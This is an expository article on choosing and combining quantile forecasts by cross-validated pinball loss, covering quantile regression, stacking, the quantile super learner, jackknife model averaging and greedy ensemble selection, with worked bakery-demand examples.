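# Choosing and Combining Quantile Forecasts by Cross-Validated Quantile Loss

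## Quantile forecasts and the loss that scores them

A quantile forecast gives the value that an uncertain outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. A bakery that expects demand of 140 loaves or fewer on nine days out of ten has made a forecast at quantile level (τ) 0.9. Several quantiles together, say at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, show both the middle of the outcome's distribution and its spread. Forecasters of electricity load, epidemics, sunshine and retail sales often publish their predictions in this form. Many statistical and machine-learning methods produce quantile forecasts, and it is rarely clear beforehand which will do best on a new dataset. The usual approach is to train all of them on part of the data, measure each one's error on the rest with a loss function made for quantiles, and either keep the method with the lowest loss or blend several.

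Let F(y) be the probability that the outcome Y is at or below y. The quantile at level τ is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least τ, so the median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. Forecasters nearly always have some inputs x, such as the day of the week, the price and the weather. They then forecast the conditional quantile, which is the quantile of Y among cases with the same x. The bakery's 0.9 quantile might be 140 loaves across all days of the year and 190 on a Saturday in December.

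The level to forecast depends on what the errors cost. Operations researchers study this as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose a stock before seeing demand, and loses c_u on every unit of unmet demand and c_o on every unit left over. Chen and Ma (2024) explain in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* that the best stock is the quantile of demand at level c_u / (c_u + c_o). If a missed sale costs the bakery 90 cents of profit and an unsold loaf costs it 10 cents, the level is 0.9. A large retailer makes many such decisions with different costs, so it wants forecasts at many levels. Entrants in the contest described in *The M5 uncertainty competition* had to forecast nine quantiles, from τ = 0.005 to τ = 0.995, for each of 42,840 series of Walmart sales.

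### The pinball loss

The pinball loss, or quantile loss, turns those unequal costs into a score. For an outcome y and a forecast q it equals

τ (y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y ≤ q.

At τ = 0.9, a forecast of 100 has a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the outcome is 110, and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if the outcome is 90. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights forecasts that are too low and too high equally, so it is half the absolute error.

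The reason for using this loss is that its expected value is lowest at the true quantile, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast q by a small step. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q, and the loss falls by τ per unit of the step. With probability F(q) the outcome lies at or below q, and the loss rises by 1 − τ per unit. The expected change per unit is

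(1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

This is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches the true quantile and rises afterwards. Koenker's *Quantile Regression* derives the same condition by differentiating the expected loss. The argument does not require a normal distribution or constant spread. If F equals τ over an interval, every forecast in that interval minimizes the expected loss. For example, when demand is either 80 or 120 with equal probability, any forecast of the median between 80 and 120 has the same expected loss.

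Adding up the small changes gives the excess risk, the amount by which the expected loss of q exceeds that of the true quantile q\*. Chen and Ma write it as the integral of F(z) − τ from q\* to q. Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150 loaves. The 0.9 quantile is 140, and a bakery that forecasts exactly 140 still has an average daily loss of 4.5 because demand remains uncertain. The average loss is 5.0 for a forecast of 130 and 12.5 for a forecast of 100. A pinball loss of, say, 5 therefore means little until it is compared with the losses of other methods on the same data. The loss curve in this example is also very flat near its minimum, so a forecast that is ten loaves off the true quantile adds only 0.5 to the average loss.

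Because of that flatness, a low excess risk generally guarantees closeness to the true quantile only in a weak sense. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, proved a stronger guarantee for outcomes with a bounded range. If enough outcomes fall close to the quantile on both sides, the average distance between forecast and quantile is at most a constant times the square root of the excess risk. Where outcomes are sparser, as they can be in a thin tail, the guarantee weakens, and a method with nearly the lowest possible loss may still be some way from the quantile. This is one reason a low pinball loss does not ensure that a prediction interval has good coverage, i.e. that it contains the promised share of outcomes.

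### Linear quantile regression and other candidates

Without inputs, the constant forecast that minimises total pinball loss over a sample is the sample quantile, which can also be found by sorting. Sorting has no obvious counterpart when there are inputs, but the loss can still be minimised. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978), the founding paper of linear quantile regression, takes this approach. The forecast is a linear function of the inputs, x·β, and the method picks the coefficients β with the lowest total pinball loss on the training data, separately for each level τ. The median version is much older. Edgeworth proposed it in 1888, and Boscovich had a closely related method in the eighteenth century, but Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, knew of nobody before the 1970s who had thought the other quantiles worth modelling.

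The pinball loss has a kink at zero, so there is no neat formula for β as there is in least squares. There is something nearly as good, because the problem is a linear program: a linear cost to minimise under linear constraints. For each data point i, split the gap between the outcome and the fitted value into a part above, u_i, and a part below, v_i. Then

minimise Σ [τ u_i + (1 − τ) v_i]

subject to y_i = x_i·β + u_i − v_i, with u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0.

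At the optimum, at least one of u_i and v_i is zero, since otherwise lowering both by the same amount would still satisfy the constraint and reduce the objective. The objective then equals the pinball loss, and standard solvers can find the minimum. Koenker's software uses a simplex method by default, which moves along the edges of the feasible region. In *Quantile Regression in R*, Koenker suggests an interior-point method for more than a few thousand observations.

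Barring coincidences in the data, a quantile regression with p coefficients always has a solution that passes exactly through p data points, and if the model has an intercept, the share of points strictly below the fit lies between τ − p/n and τ, where n is the sample size. Boscovich's five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude can be joined in pairs by ten lines, and Koenker shows that quantile regression selects only four of them as τ runs from 0 to 1.

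Koenker illustrates what quantile regression adds to ordinary regression with data on 235 working-class households from nineteenth-century Belgium. For each extra unit of income, median food spending rises by 0.56, the 0.05 quantile by 0.34 and the 0.95 quantile by 0.71. Food spending therefore varies more among richer households, which a single least-squares slope would not show.

A straight line is still a straight line, though, and plenty of other methods drop the restriction. In the language of model selection each is a candidate, meaning any procedure that turns training data into a quantile predictor, and the set of candidates on offer is the library. Susmann and Chambaz (2023), in *Quantile Super Learning for independent and online settings*, list a typical library, in which linear quantile regression sits next to the following:

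- Quantile forests grow many decision trees and read the quantile off the training outcomes that land in the same leaves as the new case.
- Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each one fitted to reduce the pinball loss that remains.
- Quantile additive models sum a smooth curve for each input.
- Quantile neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights and tune those weights to lower the pinball loss.

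Past rankings are a poor guide to which method will win. Classical time-series methods such as exponential smoothing came out ahead in the earlier M competitions, a long-running series of forecasting contests. Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks beat them in the M5 contest on the Walmart data, according to *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023).

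### One score for several quantiles

A forecast with several quantiles has a pinball loss at each level, and the natural summary is the average. This average is equivalent to a score for prediction intervals. Epidemiologists usually state forecasts as central prediction intervals, such as an 80% interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The interval score of such a forecast is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times its distance to the nearer end, where 1 − α is the nominal share of outcomes inside. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the interval scores at several levels with the absolute error of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, show that with the usual weights the WIS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all the levels.

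To illustrate the identity, let the forecasts at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 be 60, 80 and 100, and let the outcome be 110. The pinball losses are 5, 15 and 9, and twice their average is 19.3. The 80% interval has a width of 40 and the outcome misses it by 10, so with α = 0.2 the interval score is 40 + (2/0.2) × 10 = 140. The usual weights are α/2 = 0.1 for the interval score and 1/2 for the median's absolute error, which is 30. The weighted sum is 14 + 15 = 29, and dividing it by the number of intervals plus one half, or 1.5, also gives 19.3.

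As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS of a predicted distribution F is the squared difference between F(z) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, integrated over all z. It also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. A method trained to minimise the pinball loss summed over many levels therefore minimises the WIS and, approximately, the CRPS, as Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*.

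In practice, the WIS approximates the CRPS well. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected American forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions, asked teams for 23 quantiles, equivalent to the median and eleven intervals. These levels are slightly closer together in the tails, so the resulting WIS gives a little more weight to extreme outcomes. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models with the same levels, the WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly. Forecasters still use the same eleven intervals, as in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026).

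These scores reflect a value judgement that how far a forecast was from the outcome should matter. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The logarithmic score narrowly favours the first, because its wider tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The WIS favours the second, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles lie closer to 190. The second forecast was more useful for somebody planning hospital beds. The pinball family is also the practical choice, because nobody can compute a logarithmic score from a list of quantiles without guessing at the tails.

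### Why the training data cannot pick the winner

Choosing the candidate with the lowest average pinball loss on its own training data favours the most flexible candidate, almost regardless of how well it forecasts new days. For example, a method could memorise the bakery's records, forecasting the recorded sales for any day in the training data and the sales of the most similar past day for a new one. Its training loss would be zero at every τ. If demand is uniform between 50 and 150 whatever the inputs, as in the earlier example, its forecast for a new day is a random draw from that range, with an expected pinball loss of 16.7. The constant forecast of 140 has an expected loss of only 4.5 on new days, although its training loss is higher.

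Less extreme methods show the same effect. If one family of functions contains another, the minimum training loss over the larger family is never higher, so a linear model with twenty inputs always fits the training data at least as well as one restricted to ten of them. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, describe the excess risk of a fitted model as roughly the sum of a bias, which shrinks as the family grows, and an estimation error, which in simple cases grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Training loss reflects the fall in bias but not the rise in estimation error.

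V-fold cross-validation measures loss on data that played no part in the training, without giving up any data for good. It goes like this:

1. Split the n data points at random into V groups of about equal size, the folds.
2. For each fold, train every candidate on the other V − 1 folds and predict the points in the fold left out.
3. After V rounds, every data point has one out-of-fold prediction from each candidate. Average the pinball loss of these predictions to get each candidate's cross-validated loss.

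With K candidates and V folds, this takes K × V fits, so five candidates and ten folds require 50 fits. The analyst then keeps the candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss, or uses the out-of-fold predictions to weight several candidates, and retrains those selected on all the data.

With V folds, each model trains on only (1 − 1/V)n points, so the cross-validated loss somewhat overstates the loss of a model trained on all n, especially when V is small. Leave-one-out, where V = n, nearly removes this bias but requires n fits per candidate. According to *An Empirical Comparison of V-fold Penalisation and Cross Validation for Model Selection* (2012), Geisser introduced V-fold splitting as an alternative that needs less computation. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) proved that, to a first approximation, the number of folds has little effect on the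 noise in the estimate. Their result covers any loss that averages over observations, including the pinball loss. V-fold splitting tests every point equally often, which gives it the lowest first-order variance of any scheme that trains on the same fraction of the data. Repeated random splits add noise because they test some points more often than others by chance.

*An Empirical Comparison* reports that ten-fold cross-validation is better than leave-one-out for choosing among candidates, even though leave-one-out estimates their loss better. It attributes this to ten-fold's bias, which helps when data are few or moderate in number. A plausible mechanism is that flexible methods suffer most from losing a tenth of their training data, so the bias favours simpler ones.

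All of this assumes that the held-out points are independent of the training points. Shuffled folds break that assumption when the data come in time order, because yesterday's sales are a strong predictor of today's. Arlot and Celisse distinguish picking the model that predicts best from identifying the true model, and cite a proof by Yang that in regression no selection procedure can be optimal for both. A forecaster who selects by pinball loss is trying to predict well, and should not take the selected model as the correct description of how the data arose.

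## From stacked generalization to the quantile super learner

Selection by cross-validated loss uses the out-of-fold predictions only to rank the candidates. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) uses them to train a second model, now usually called the meta-learner. Suppose the bakery has five candidates and records for a thousand days. The out-of-fold predictions form a table with a thousand rows and five columns, with a known outcome for each row. The meta-learner learns to predict the outcome from the five columns. To forecast a new day, the bakery retrains the five candidates on all the data and feeds their predictions to the meta-learner.

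Many older methods are stacking with a very simple meta-learner. A meta-learner that copies the column with the smallest error gives ordinary selection by cross-validation, and one that averages the columns without looking at the outcomes gives the simple average of the candidates. Wolpert called both "extraordinarily dumb" and expected better meta-learners to give better predictions, since nobody would use such crude rules on the original data. The argument was an analogy, supported by two small experiments, one of them on turning text into speech sounds. Wolpert proved no theorem and conceded that a single candidate would sometimes do better, and the choice of candidates and meta-learner remained a "black art".

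The idea of weighting models by their held-out predictions is slightly older than stacked generalization. In a footnote, Wolpert credits Gustafson, Little and Simon, who in 1990 used leave-one-out predictions to find a restricted linear combination of models for problems in hydrodynamics.

### Non-negative weights, then a theory

Leo Breiman, a statistician, proposed a specific meta-learner for regression in 1996. It is a weighted sum of the candidates' predictions, with the weights chosen by least squares and none allowed below zero. The constraint deals with a problem peculiar to stacking, which is that all the columns are predictions of the same thing and so tend to be near copies of each other. Unrestricted least squares can then exploit tiny differences between them. For example, weights of 50 and −49 sum to one, but if the two candidates forecast 100 and 101 loaves, the combination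 forecasts 51. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one always give a forecast between the lowest and the highest candidate. (Breiman required only the first condition.)

Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe the constraint as crucial to Breiman's success in beating the best single predictor. Breiman's evidence came from regression trees of different sizes and from simulations with linear models. Klusowski, in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, points out that Breiman wrote only that stacking "appears" to beat the predictor chosen by cross-validation, and that there was no general proof.

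Theory was first developed for the simpler rule, the discrete selector, which keeps the one candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss. Its natural benchmark is the oracle, the choice one would make if the true risk of every candidate were known. An oracle inequality bounds how much worse the data-driven choice can be. Dudoit and van der Laan (2003), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*, and a companion paper by van der Laan and Dudoit from the same year developed such results for general loss functions and candidates of any kind. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, credit earlier oracle inequalities for cross-validation to Devroye and Lugosi in 2001 and to Györfi and colleagues in 2002, and describe their own contribution as refining and extending them,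 for example to unbounded regression errors.

The 2006 paper includes a section on absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, so an oracle inequality of this kind existed for the median long before anyone wrote about a quantile super learner. None of these results covers leave-one-out cross-validation, because Dudoit and van der Laan assume that the held-out sets grow without limit, and van der Vaart and colleagues assume that each one contains at least a fixed fraction of the data.

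Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, combined stacking with the theory of the cross-validated selector. The paper usually gets credit for the name, although they also call their earlier proposal, which was just the discrete selector, super learning. The new version adds a regression of the outcome on the out-of-fold predictions. This is stacking with V folds, though the paper does not cite Breiman (1996). The connection to the theory was new. If every point on a fine grid of possible weights is treated as a candidate, choosing weights is the same as choosing among a very large number of candidates, which the theorem for the selector already covers. With three methods and weights in steps of 0.01 there are 5,151 candidates, but the error term in the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number.

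The 2007 experiments all used squared error. In four simulated problems with 200 training points each, the super learner's overall error was 0.19 times that of ordinary least squares, compared with 0.38 for the best single candidate, a method that fits bent lines. On drug-resistance data from 740 HIV samples, the super learner's ratio was 0.87, and no candidate did better than least squares. On a diabetes dataset, the super learner tied with the best candidate at 0.98. The meta-learner was unconstrained least squares. In one simulation, two of its six weights were −0.73 and −0.92, yet the super learner had about half the error of the best candidate, so Breiman's constraint is not always necessary. Van der Laan and colleagues list non-negative weights that sum to one as an option.

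They also say that the method extends to any quantity that minimises an expected loss. A conditional quantile is such a quantity, so in a sense the 2007 method already covered the quantile super learner, with only the loss to change. Others extended the method to different losses first. Susmann and Chambaz list a 2016 extension to the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases, and a 2022 extension to the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Greedy ensemble selection, a 2004 method that adds candidates to an ensemble one at a time, could also use any loss the user chose.

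### A separate line on quantiles

Meanwhile, people who worked with quantiles were combining them for other reasons. The oldest example is from 1912, when Stella Vincent, who studied how white rats learn mazes, wanted an average learning curve for animals that had needed different numbers of trials. Vincent cut each animal's record into the same number of equal parts and averaged the first parts, the second parts and so on. Psychologists later averaged the quantiles of reaction times in the same way, and statisticians call this method Vincentization.

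Averaging quantiles gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Suppose two normal forecasts of demand have means of 80 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging them quantile by quantile gives a normal distribution with mean 100 and the same standard deviation. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of about 22. The quantile super learner, like any method that weights quantile forecasts level by level, performs a weighted version of Vincent's quantile averaging.

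Vincent used equal weights, and methods that set the weights by past pinball loss came much later. In 2009, Kejia Shan and Yuhong Yang published a method for combining regression quantile estimators, because they had observed that the best candidate at one quantile level is often not the best at another. They weighted the candidates by their performance at each level and proved oracle inequalities, under which the combination does almost as well as the best candidate. They probably have the strongest claim to priority in combining quantile estimators this way, as they used the pinball loss and proved a guarantee at levels other than the median.

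In 2015, Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron published quantile regression averaging for electricity price forecasting. The method uses point forecasts from several models as the inputs of a linear quantile regression. In Wolpert's terms, it is stacking in which only the meta-learner forecasts quantiles and minimises pinball loss.

### Jackknife model averaging for quantile regressions

The most developed method on this side came from econometrics. Economists often have many plausible regressions with different inputs, and they average them to reduce the risk of picking a bad one. In 2007, Hansen proposed choosing the weights by a criterion that penalises the number of coefficients. Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, chose them by leave-one-out cross-validation instead ("jackknife" is an old name for recomputing a statistic with one observation removed). Both methods estimate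 the conditional mean. Lu and Su (2015), in *Jackknife model averaging for quantile regressions*, extended the cross-validation method to quantiles.

The candidates are K linear quantile regressions at the same level τ, each with its own set of inputs. For each observation i, refit every candidate without that observation and forecast it. Call the forecast of candidate k q_ik. The weights are then the solution of

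minimise (1/n) Σ_i ρ_τ(y_i − Σ_k w_k q_ik)

subject to w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1,

where ρ_τ is the pinball loss as a function of outcome minus forecast. Phella (2020), in *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions*, points out that without the constraints this would be a quantile regression of the outcome on the leave-one-out forecasts. With them it is still a linear program, so a standard solver finds the weights. The final forecast applies them to the K regressions fitted on all the data.

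A small example for the bakery at τ = 0.9, with two candidates and three days:

| Day | Candidate A | Candidate B | Outcome | 0.6 A + 0.4 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 160 | 136 | 136 |
| 2 | 150 | 130 | 135 | 142 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 120 | 138 |

The total pinball loss is 16.9 for A and 9.9 for B. The best weight on A is 0.6, which brings the total down to 2.5. The loss is a piecewise linear function of the weight, so its minimum is at a kink, here the point where the blend exactly matches the outcome of day 1. Note that A gets the larger weight although it is much the worse candidate on its own. A helps because it is high on day 2, when B is too low, so the weights cannot serve as a ranking of the candidates. (Three days are of course far too few to trust any weight.)

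Lu and Su prove that the jackknife weights are asymptotically optimal. Let FPE(w), the final prediction error, be the expected pinball loss on a new observation when the forecast uses weights w. As the sample grows, the ratio of the FPE at the jackknife weights to the lowest FPE among all allowed weights tends to one. The result does not assume that any of the regressions is correct, and it allows the number of coefficients to grow with the sample.

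This result is weaker than it may seem, because the ratio compares total losses, which include noise. In the earlier uniform-demand example, even a perfect forecast has an average loss of 4.5, so a forecast with a loss of 4.59 is within 2% of the minimum while missing the quantile by about four loaves. Because the noise keeps the denominator well above zero, the ratio tends to one whenever the gap in loss tends to zero, however slowly. The oracle inequalities of van der Vaart and colleagues compare excess risks and include a rate, but they exclude leave-one-out, the scheme that Lu and Su's theorem covers.

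Because leave-one-out needs so many fits, Lu and Su also offer a cheaper criterion, the quantile regression information criterion (QRIC), which needs only one fit per candidate. As Phella writes it, QRIC is the total training loss of the weighted forecast plus

[τ(1 − τ) / f] × Σ_k w_k r_k,

where r_k is the number of coefficients in candidate k and f is the density of the errors at their τ quantile. The second term makes up for the optimism of training loss. Its weak point is f, which the analyst has to estimate and which is hard to estimate in the tails, where there are few observations. Phella kept to levels between 0.1 and 0.9 partly for this reason.

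In the working-paper version, Lu and Su (2014) report that the jackknife weights gave significant gains in simulations over other selection and averaging methods, especially at extreme quantiles. Phella's independent test on British data gave more mixed results. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the jackknife and QRIC weights beat equal weights at most quantile levels. For inflation, a quantile regression on only the previous quarter's inflation beat every averaging method.

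Later papers generalized the set-up. *Jackknife Model Averaging for Composite Quantile Regression* (2019) averages the leave-one-out pinball loss over several levels and chooses one set of weights for all of them. *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* (2025) uses ordinary cross-validation folds instead of leave-one-out and covers a range of losses, including the pinball loss.

### Where the lines meet

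Susmann and Chambaz (preprint 2023; *Computational Statistics and Data Analysis*, 2025) use the pinball loss in the super learner. Their discrete version keeps one candidate, and their continuous version combines candidates using non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise the cross-validated pinball loss. If every fold holds a single observation and the library contains only linear quantile regressions, the continuous version minimises the same criterion as Lu and Su's method. The two lines of work seem to have reached this criterion independently, since Susmann and Chambaz's review of earlier work covers Wolpert, Breiman and van der Laan but mentions neither Lu and Su nor Shan and Yang.

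Most of the construction is therefore borrowed. The out-of-fold table comes from Wolpert, the non-negative weights from Breiman, and the grid that turns weights into candidates from the 2007 paper. The main theorem for independent data, which holds at every quantile level, is also close to earlier results. Its proof follows the one for the Huber loss, and the general theorem of van der Vaart and colleagues gives an error term of the same order for the pinball loss when outcomes and forecasts are bounded.

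The library became much wider than in the econometric work. Lu and Su average linear regressions, whereas Susmann and Chambaz allow any kind of candidate, including forests and neural networks. Fakoor and colleagues had already combined such models and compared them extensively, but without this kind of guarantee.

Handling data that arrive in time order took the most new work. A sequential theory of super learning had existed since 2018, but extending it to quantiles required an extra assumption. For this, Susmann and Chambaz adopted Steinwart and Christmann's condition on outcomes near the quantile.

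## Picking one candidate or weighting several

Jackknife model averaging, the quantile super learner, and most forecasting software that combines models start from the same table of out-of-fold predictions. A method can then keep the best candidate, solve for the best weights, or build an ensemble by adding one candidate at a time. This section treats one quantile level τ at a time and does not cover weights that change with the level or the inputs.

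### From the data to a forecast

The procedure is V-fold cross-validation followed by a choice. With n data points, K candidates and V folds, the steps are:

1. Train every candidate V times, leaving out one fold each time, and fill the n by K table of out-of-fold predictions. Row i and column k hold candidate k's forecast for point i, q_ik. Points that belong together, such as repeated measurements of one patient, go into the same fold. (Data in time order need a different kind of split.)
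2. Average the pinball loss down each column.
3. Use the table to pick one candidate or a set of weights w_k.
4. Retrain the chosen candidates on all n points. The forecast for a new case is the weighted sum of their forecasts.

Training in step 1 has to include every step that uses the outcomes. Suppose the bakery starts with 200 possible inputs, keeps the ten most correlated with sales over all its records, and only then splits the records into folds. The held-out days have already helped to choose the inputs, so the cross-validated loss comes out too low. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, advise treating the screening and the regression together as one candidate. Each round then repeats the screening on its own training data and may keep different inputs. Tuning works the same way, so five settings of one boosting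 method count as five candidates.

Step 1 takes KV fits and step 4 takes up to K more, for a total of at most K(V + 1), or 55 with five candidates and ten folds. If step 3 picks a single candidate, only that one needs retraining and the total is KV + 1, or 51. The fits in step 1 use slightly less data, so for a candidate whose training time is proportional to n, the whole procedure takes about V times as long as training it once. If the forecast covers several quantile levels, linear quantile regression needs a separate fit for each, while a quantile forest can estimate them all from the same trees. With nine levels, as in the M5 contest, the 55 fits would become 495 if every candidate needed a separate fit for each level.

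Most of these fits do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. *Modern Machine Learning in R*, from tlverse, describes a scheduler for the R package sl3 that spreads the fits over several processors while keeping track of which steps must wait for others. The table is also worth storing, because choosing weights takes little time next to training the candidates, and an analyst who wants to try another way of choosing can start again from step 2. SuperLearner's *NEWS* (2025), the change log of an older R package, lists a function for this, added in 2014.

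The models scored in the table train on less data than the final models, so a candidate that improves quickly with more data gets slightly less weight than it should.

### Three ways to use the table

The discrete selector keeps the candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss, which leaves the forecaster with one model to maintain and explain. It does not account for whether the candidates make their errors on the same days, and so whether a blend could cancel some of those errors.

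The weighted ensemble solves for the weights. The linear program is that of linear quantile regression, with the candidates' forecasts in place of the inputs and u_i and v_i again the parts of each gap above and below the forecast:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i [τ u_i + (1 − τ) v_i]

subject to y_i = Σ_k w_k q_ik + u_i − v_i for every i,

Σ_k w_k = 1, and w_k, u_i, v_i ≥ 0.

This is a linear program with K + 2n variables and n + 1 equations. Five candidates and a thousand days give 2,005 variables and 1,001 equations, which is small for a modern solver. Putting a weight of one on a single candidate satisfies all the constraints, so the best weights can never have a higher loss on the table than the discrete selector, though they may still do worse on new data.

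The optimization that finds the weights should include the constraint that they sum to one. For squared error, SuperLearner by default finds the best non-negative weights and then divides them by their sum. This rescaling does not preserve the optimum in general, because the best weights that sum to one need not be proportional to the best weights without that constraint. *Super Learner: A Practical Tutorial* (Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, 2026) states that it does.

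With two candidates, a grid search can replace the solver. In *Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, Browell, Gilbert and colleagues blended boosted trees with an additive model to forecast Swedish wind power. For each region and quantile level, they tried a grid of weights and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated pinball loss. The blend beat both of its components in all four regions, and the team came second. Grids soon become too large as candidates are added. In steps of 0.01, two candidates have 101 possible sets of weights and five have about 4.6 million.

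The linear program can become slow when the table is very long. Fakoor and colleagues instead use gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, each based on a small part of the data. To keep the weights valid, they write w_k = exp(φ_k) / Σ_j exp(φ_j) and adjust the φ's, which can take any value. Stopping early also limits overfitting. However, a weight of this form is never exactly zero, so the analyst has to keep running every candidate or remove the smallest weights afterwards.

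Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, proposed the third way in 2004, for libraries of thousands of models. The usual form, greedy selection with replacement, goes like this:

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For each candidate, compute the loss the ensemble would have if that candidate joined it, with the ensemble's forecast being the plain average of its members.
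3. Add the candidate that gives the lowest loss. It may already be a member, in which case it now counts once more.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of picks, and return the best ensemble met along the way.

In greedy selection, a candidate's weight is its share of the picks, so after 100 picks every weight is a multiple of 0.01. Many candidates are never picked, and the forecaster can drop them. The method works with any loss that a computer can evaluate, including those that cannot be minimized with a linear program. Automated machine-learning (AutoML) systems, which train and tune many models without an expert, often use this method. In *Q(D)O-ES*, Purucker, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that, of ten prominent open-source systems, five used greedy selection by default, one fitted a linear model to the predictions, and four returned the single best model. AutoGluon, one such system,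 uses greedy selection with 100 picks by default, according to its documentation, *Forecasting Time Series*.

### A worked example

Suppose the bakery also sells rye bread, and a missed sale of rye costs four times as much as an unsold loaf, so τ = 0.8. The bakery has out-of-fold predictions for five days from two candidates.

| Day | Outcome | A | B | Loss of A | Loss of B | 0.6 A + 0.4 B | Loss of blend |
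|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 19.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 36 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 | 42 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 43.2 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 56 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 53.6 | 0.72 |
| Mean | | | | 1.12 | 1.28 | | 0.464 |

The discrete selector picks A, which has a loss of 1.12 against 1.28 for B. The plain average of the two has a loss of 0.60, because each candidate is too low on one day, when the other is too high. The best weight on A is 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.464.

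The mean loss is lowest when the weight on A is 0.6. As the weight rises from zero, the mean loss at first falls by 1.36 per unit of weight. On day 3 the blend forecasts 36 loaves at a weight of zero, and one loaf fewer for every 0.1 of weight. While that forecast is above the outcome of 30, lowering it reduces the day's loss by 0.2 per loaf. At a weight of 0.6 the forecast reaches 30, and lowering it further adds 0.8 per loaf. The slope of the mean loss jumps from −1.36 to +0.64, so the loss starts to rise. At a weight of 2/3 the blend's forecast for day 2 passes its outcome too, and the slope rises to +1.84.

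As in the earlier three-day example, the minimum is at a kink, where the blend hits some outcome exactly, unless the best weight is zero or one. (If the loss happens to be level between two kinks, every weight between them is equally good.)

The linear program extends this argument to more candidates. It always has an optimal solution with at most as many non-zero variables as equations, here n + 1. Each day the blend misses uses one non-zero variable, u_i or v_i, and each candidate with a positive weight uses another. If m candidates have positive weights, the blend can therefore miss at most n + 1 − m days, so it hits at least m − 1 exactly. In the example, m is 2 and the blend hits one day. With five positive weights it would hit at least four days, which is harmless in a sample of a thousand days but unreasonable in a sample of five.

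Greedy selection reaches the same weights by a less direct route:

| Pick | Loss if A joins | Loss if B joins | Choice | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.28 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.60 | B | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.507 | 0.827 | A | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | B | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.464 | 0.736 | A | 3/5 |

The loss rises from 0.507 to 0.60 at the fourth pick because both possible four-member ensembles are worse than two A's and one B. The procedure has to pass through one of them to reach three A's and two B's, so a version that stopped at the first pick without an improvement would return a weight of 2/3. A sixth pick would raise the loss back to 0.507, which is why the last instruction is to return the best ensemble found so far. Purucker and colleagues note that Auto-Sklearn, one of the systems that use the method, omits this instruction and returns the final ensemble.

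### How far to trust the weights

The best weight in the example depends almost entirely on day 3, for which A predicted 26 loaves and B predicted 36. If the bakery had sold y loaves that day, with y anywhere from 26 to 36, and the other four days had stayed the same, the best weight on A would have been (36 − y)/10. All the weight would have gone to A if sales had been 26 and to B if they had been 36.

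Part of the reason is the quantile level. At τ = 0.8 only one outcome in five should be above the forecast, so five days contain about one informative shortfall per candidate. Each loaf of shortfall also adds four times as much loss as a loaf of surplus. Day 3 is the only day on which A was too low, and it contributes 3.2 of A's total loss of 5.6. Day 2 makes up half of B's total.

The loss of 0.464 is also too optimistic, because the weights were fitted to the same days on which it is measured. A fairer estimate leaves out one day at a time, chooses the weight on the other four, and measures the loss on the day left out. The weight barely changes (2/3 without day 3 and 0.6 otherwise), but the mean loss rises to 0.571. The plain average, which has no weights to fit, has a loss of 0.60, so almost four-fifths of the apparent gain from fitting disappears. The discrete selector does much worse.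 Without day 2 it picks B, which is bad on day 2, and without day 3 it picks A, which is bad on day 3. Its mean loss on the days left out is at least 1.68, worse than using either candidate throughout.

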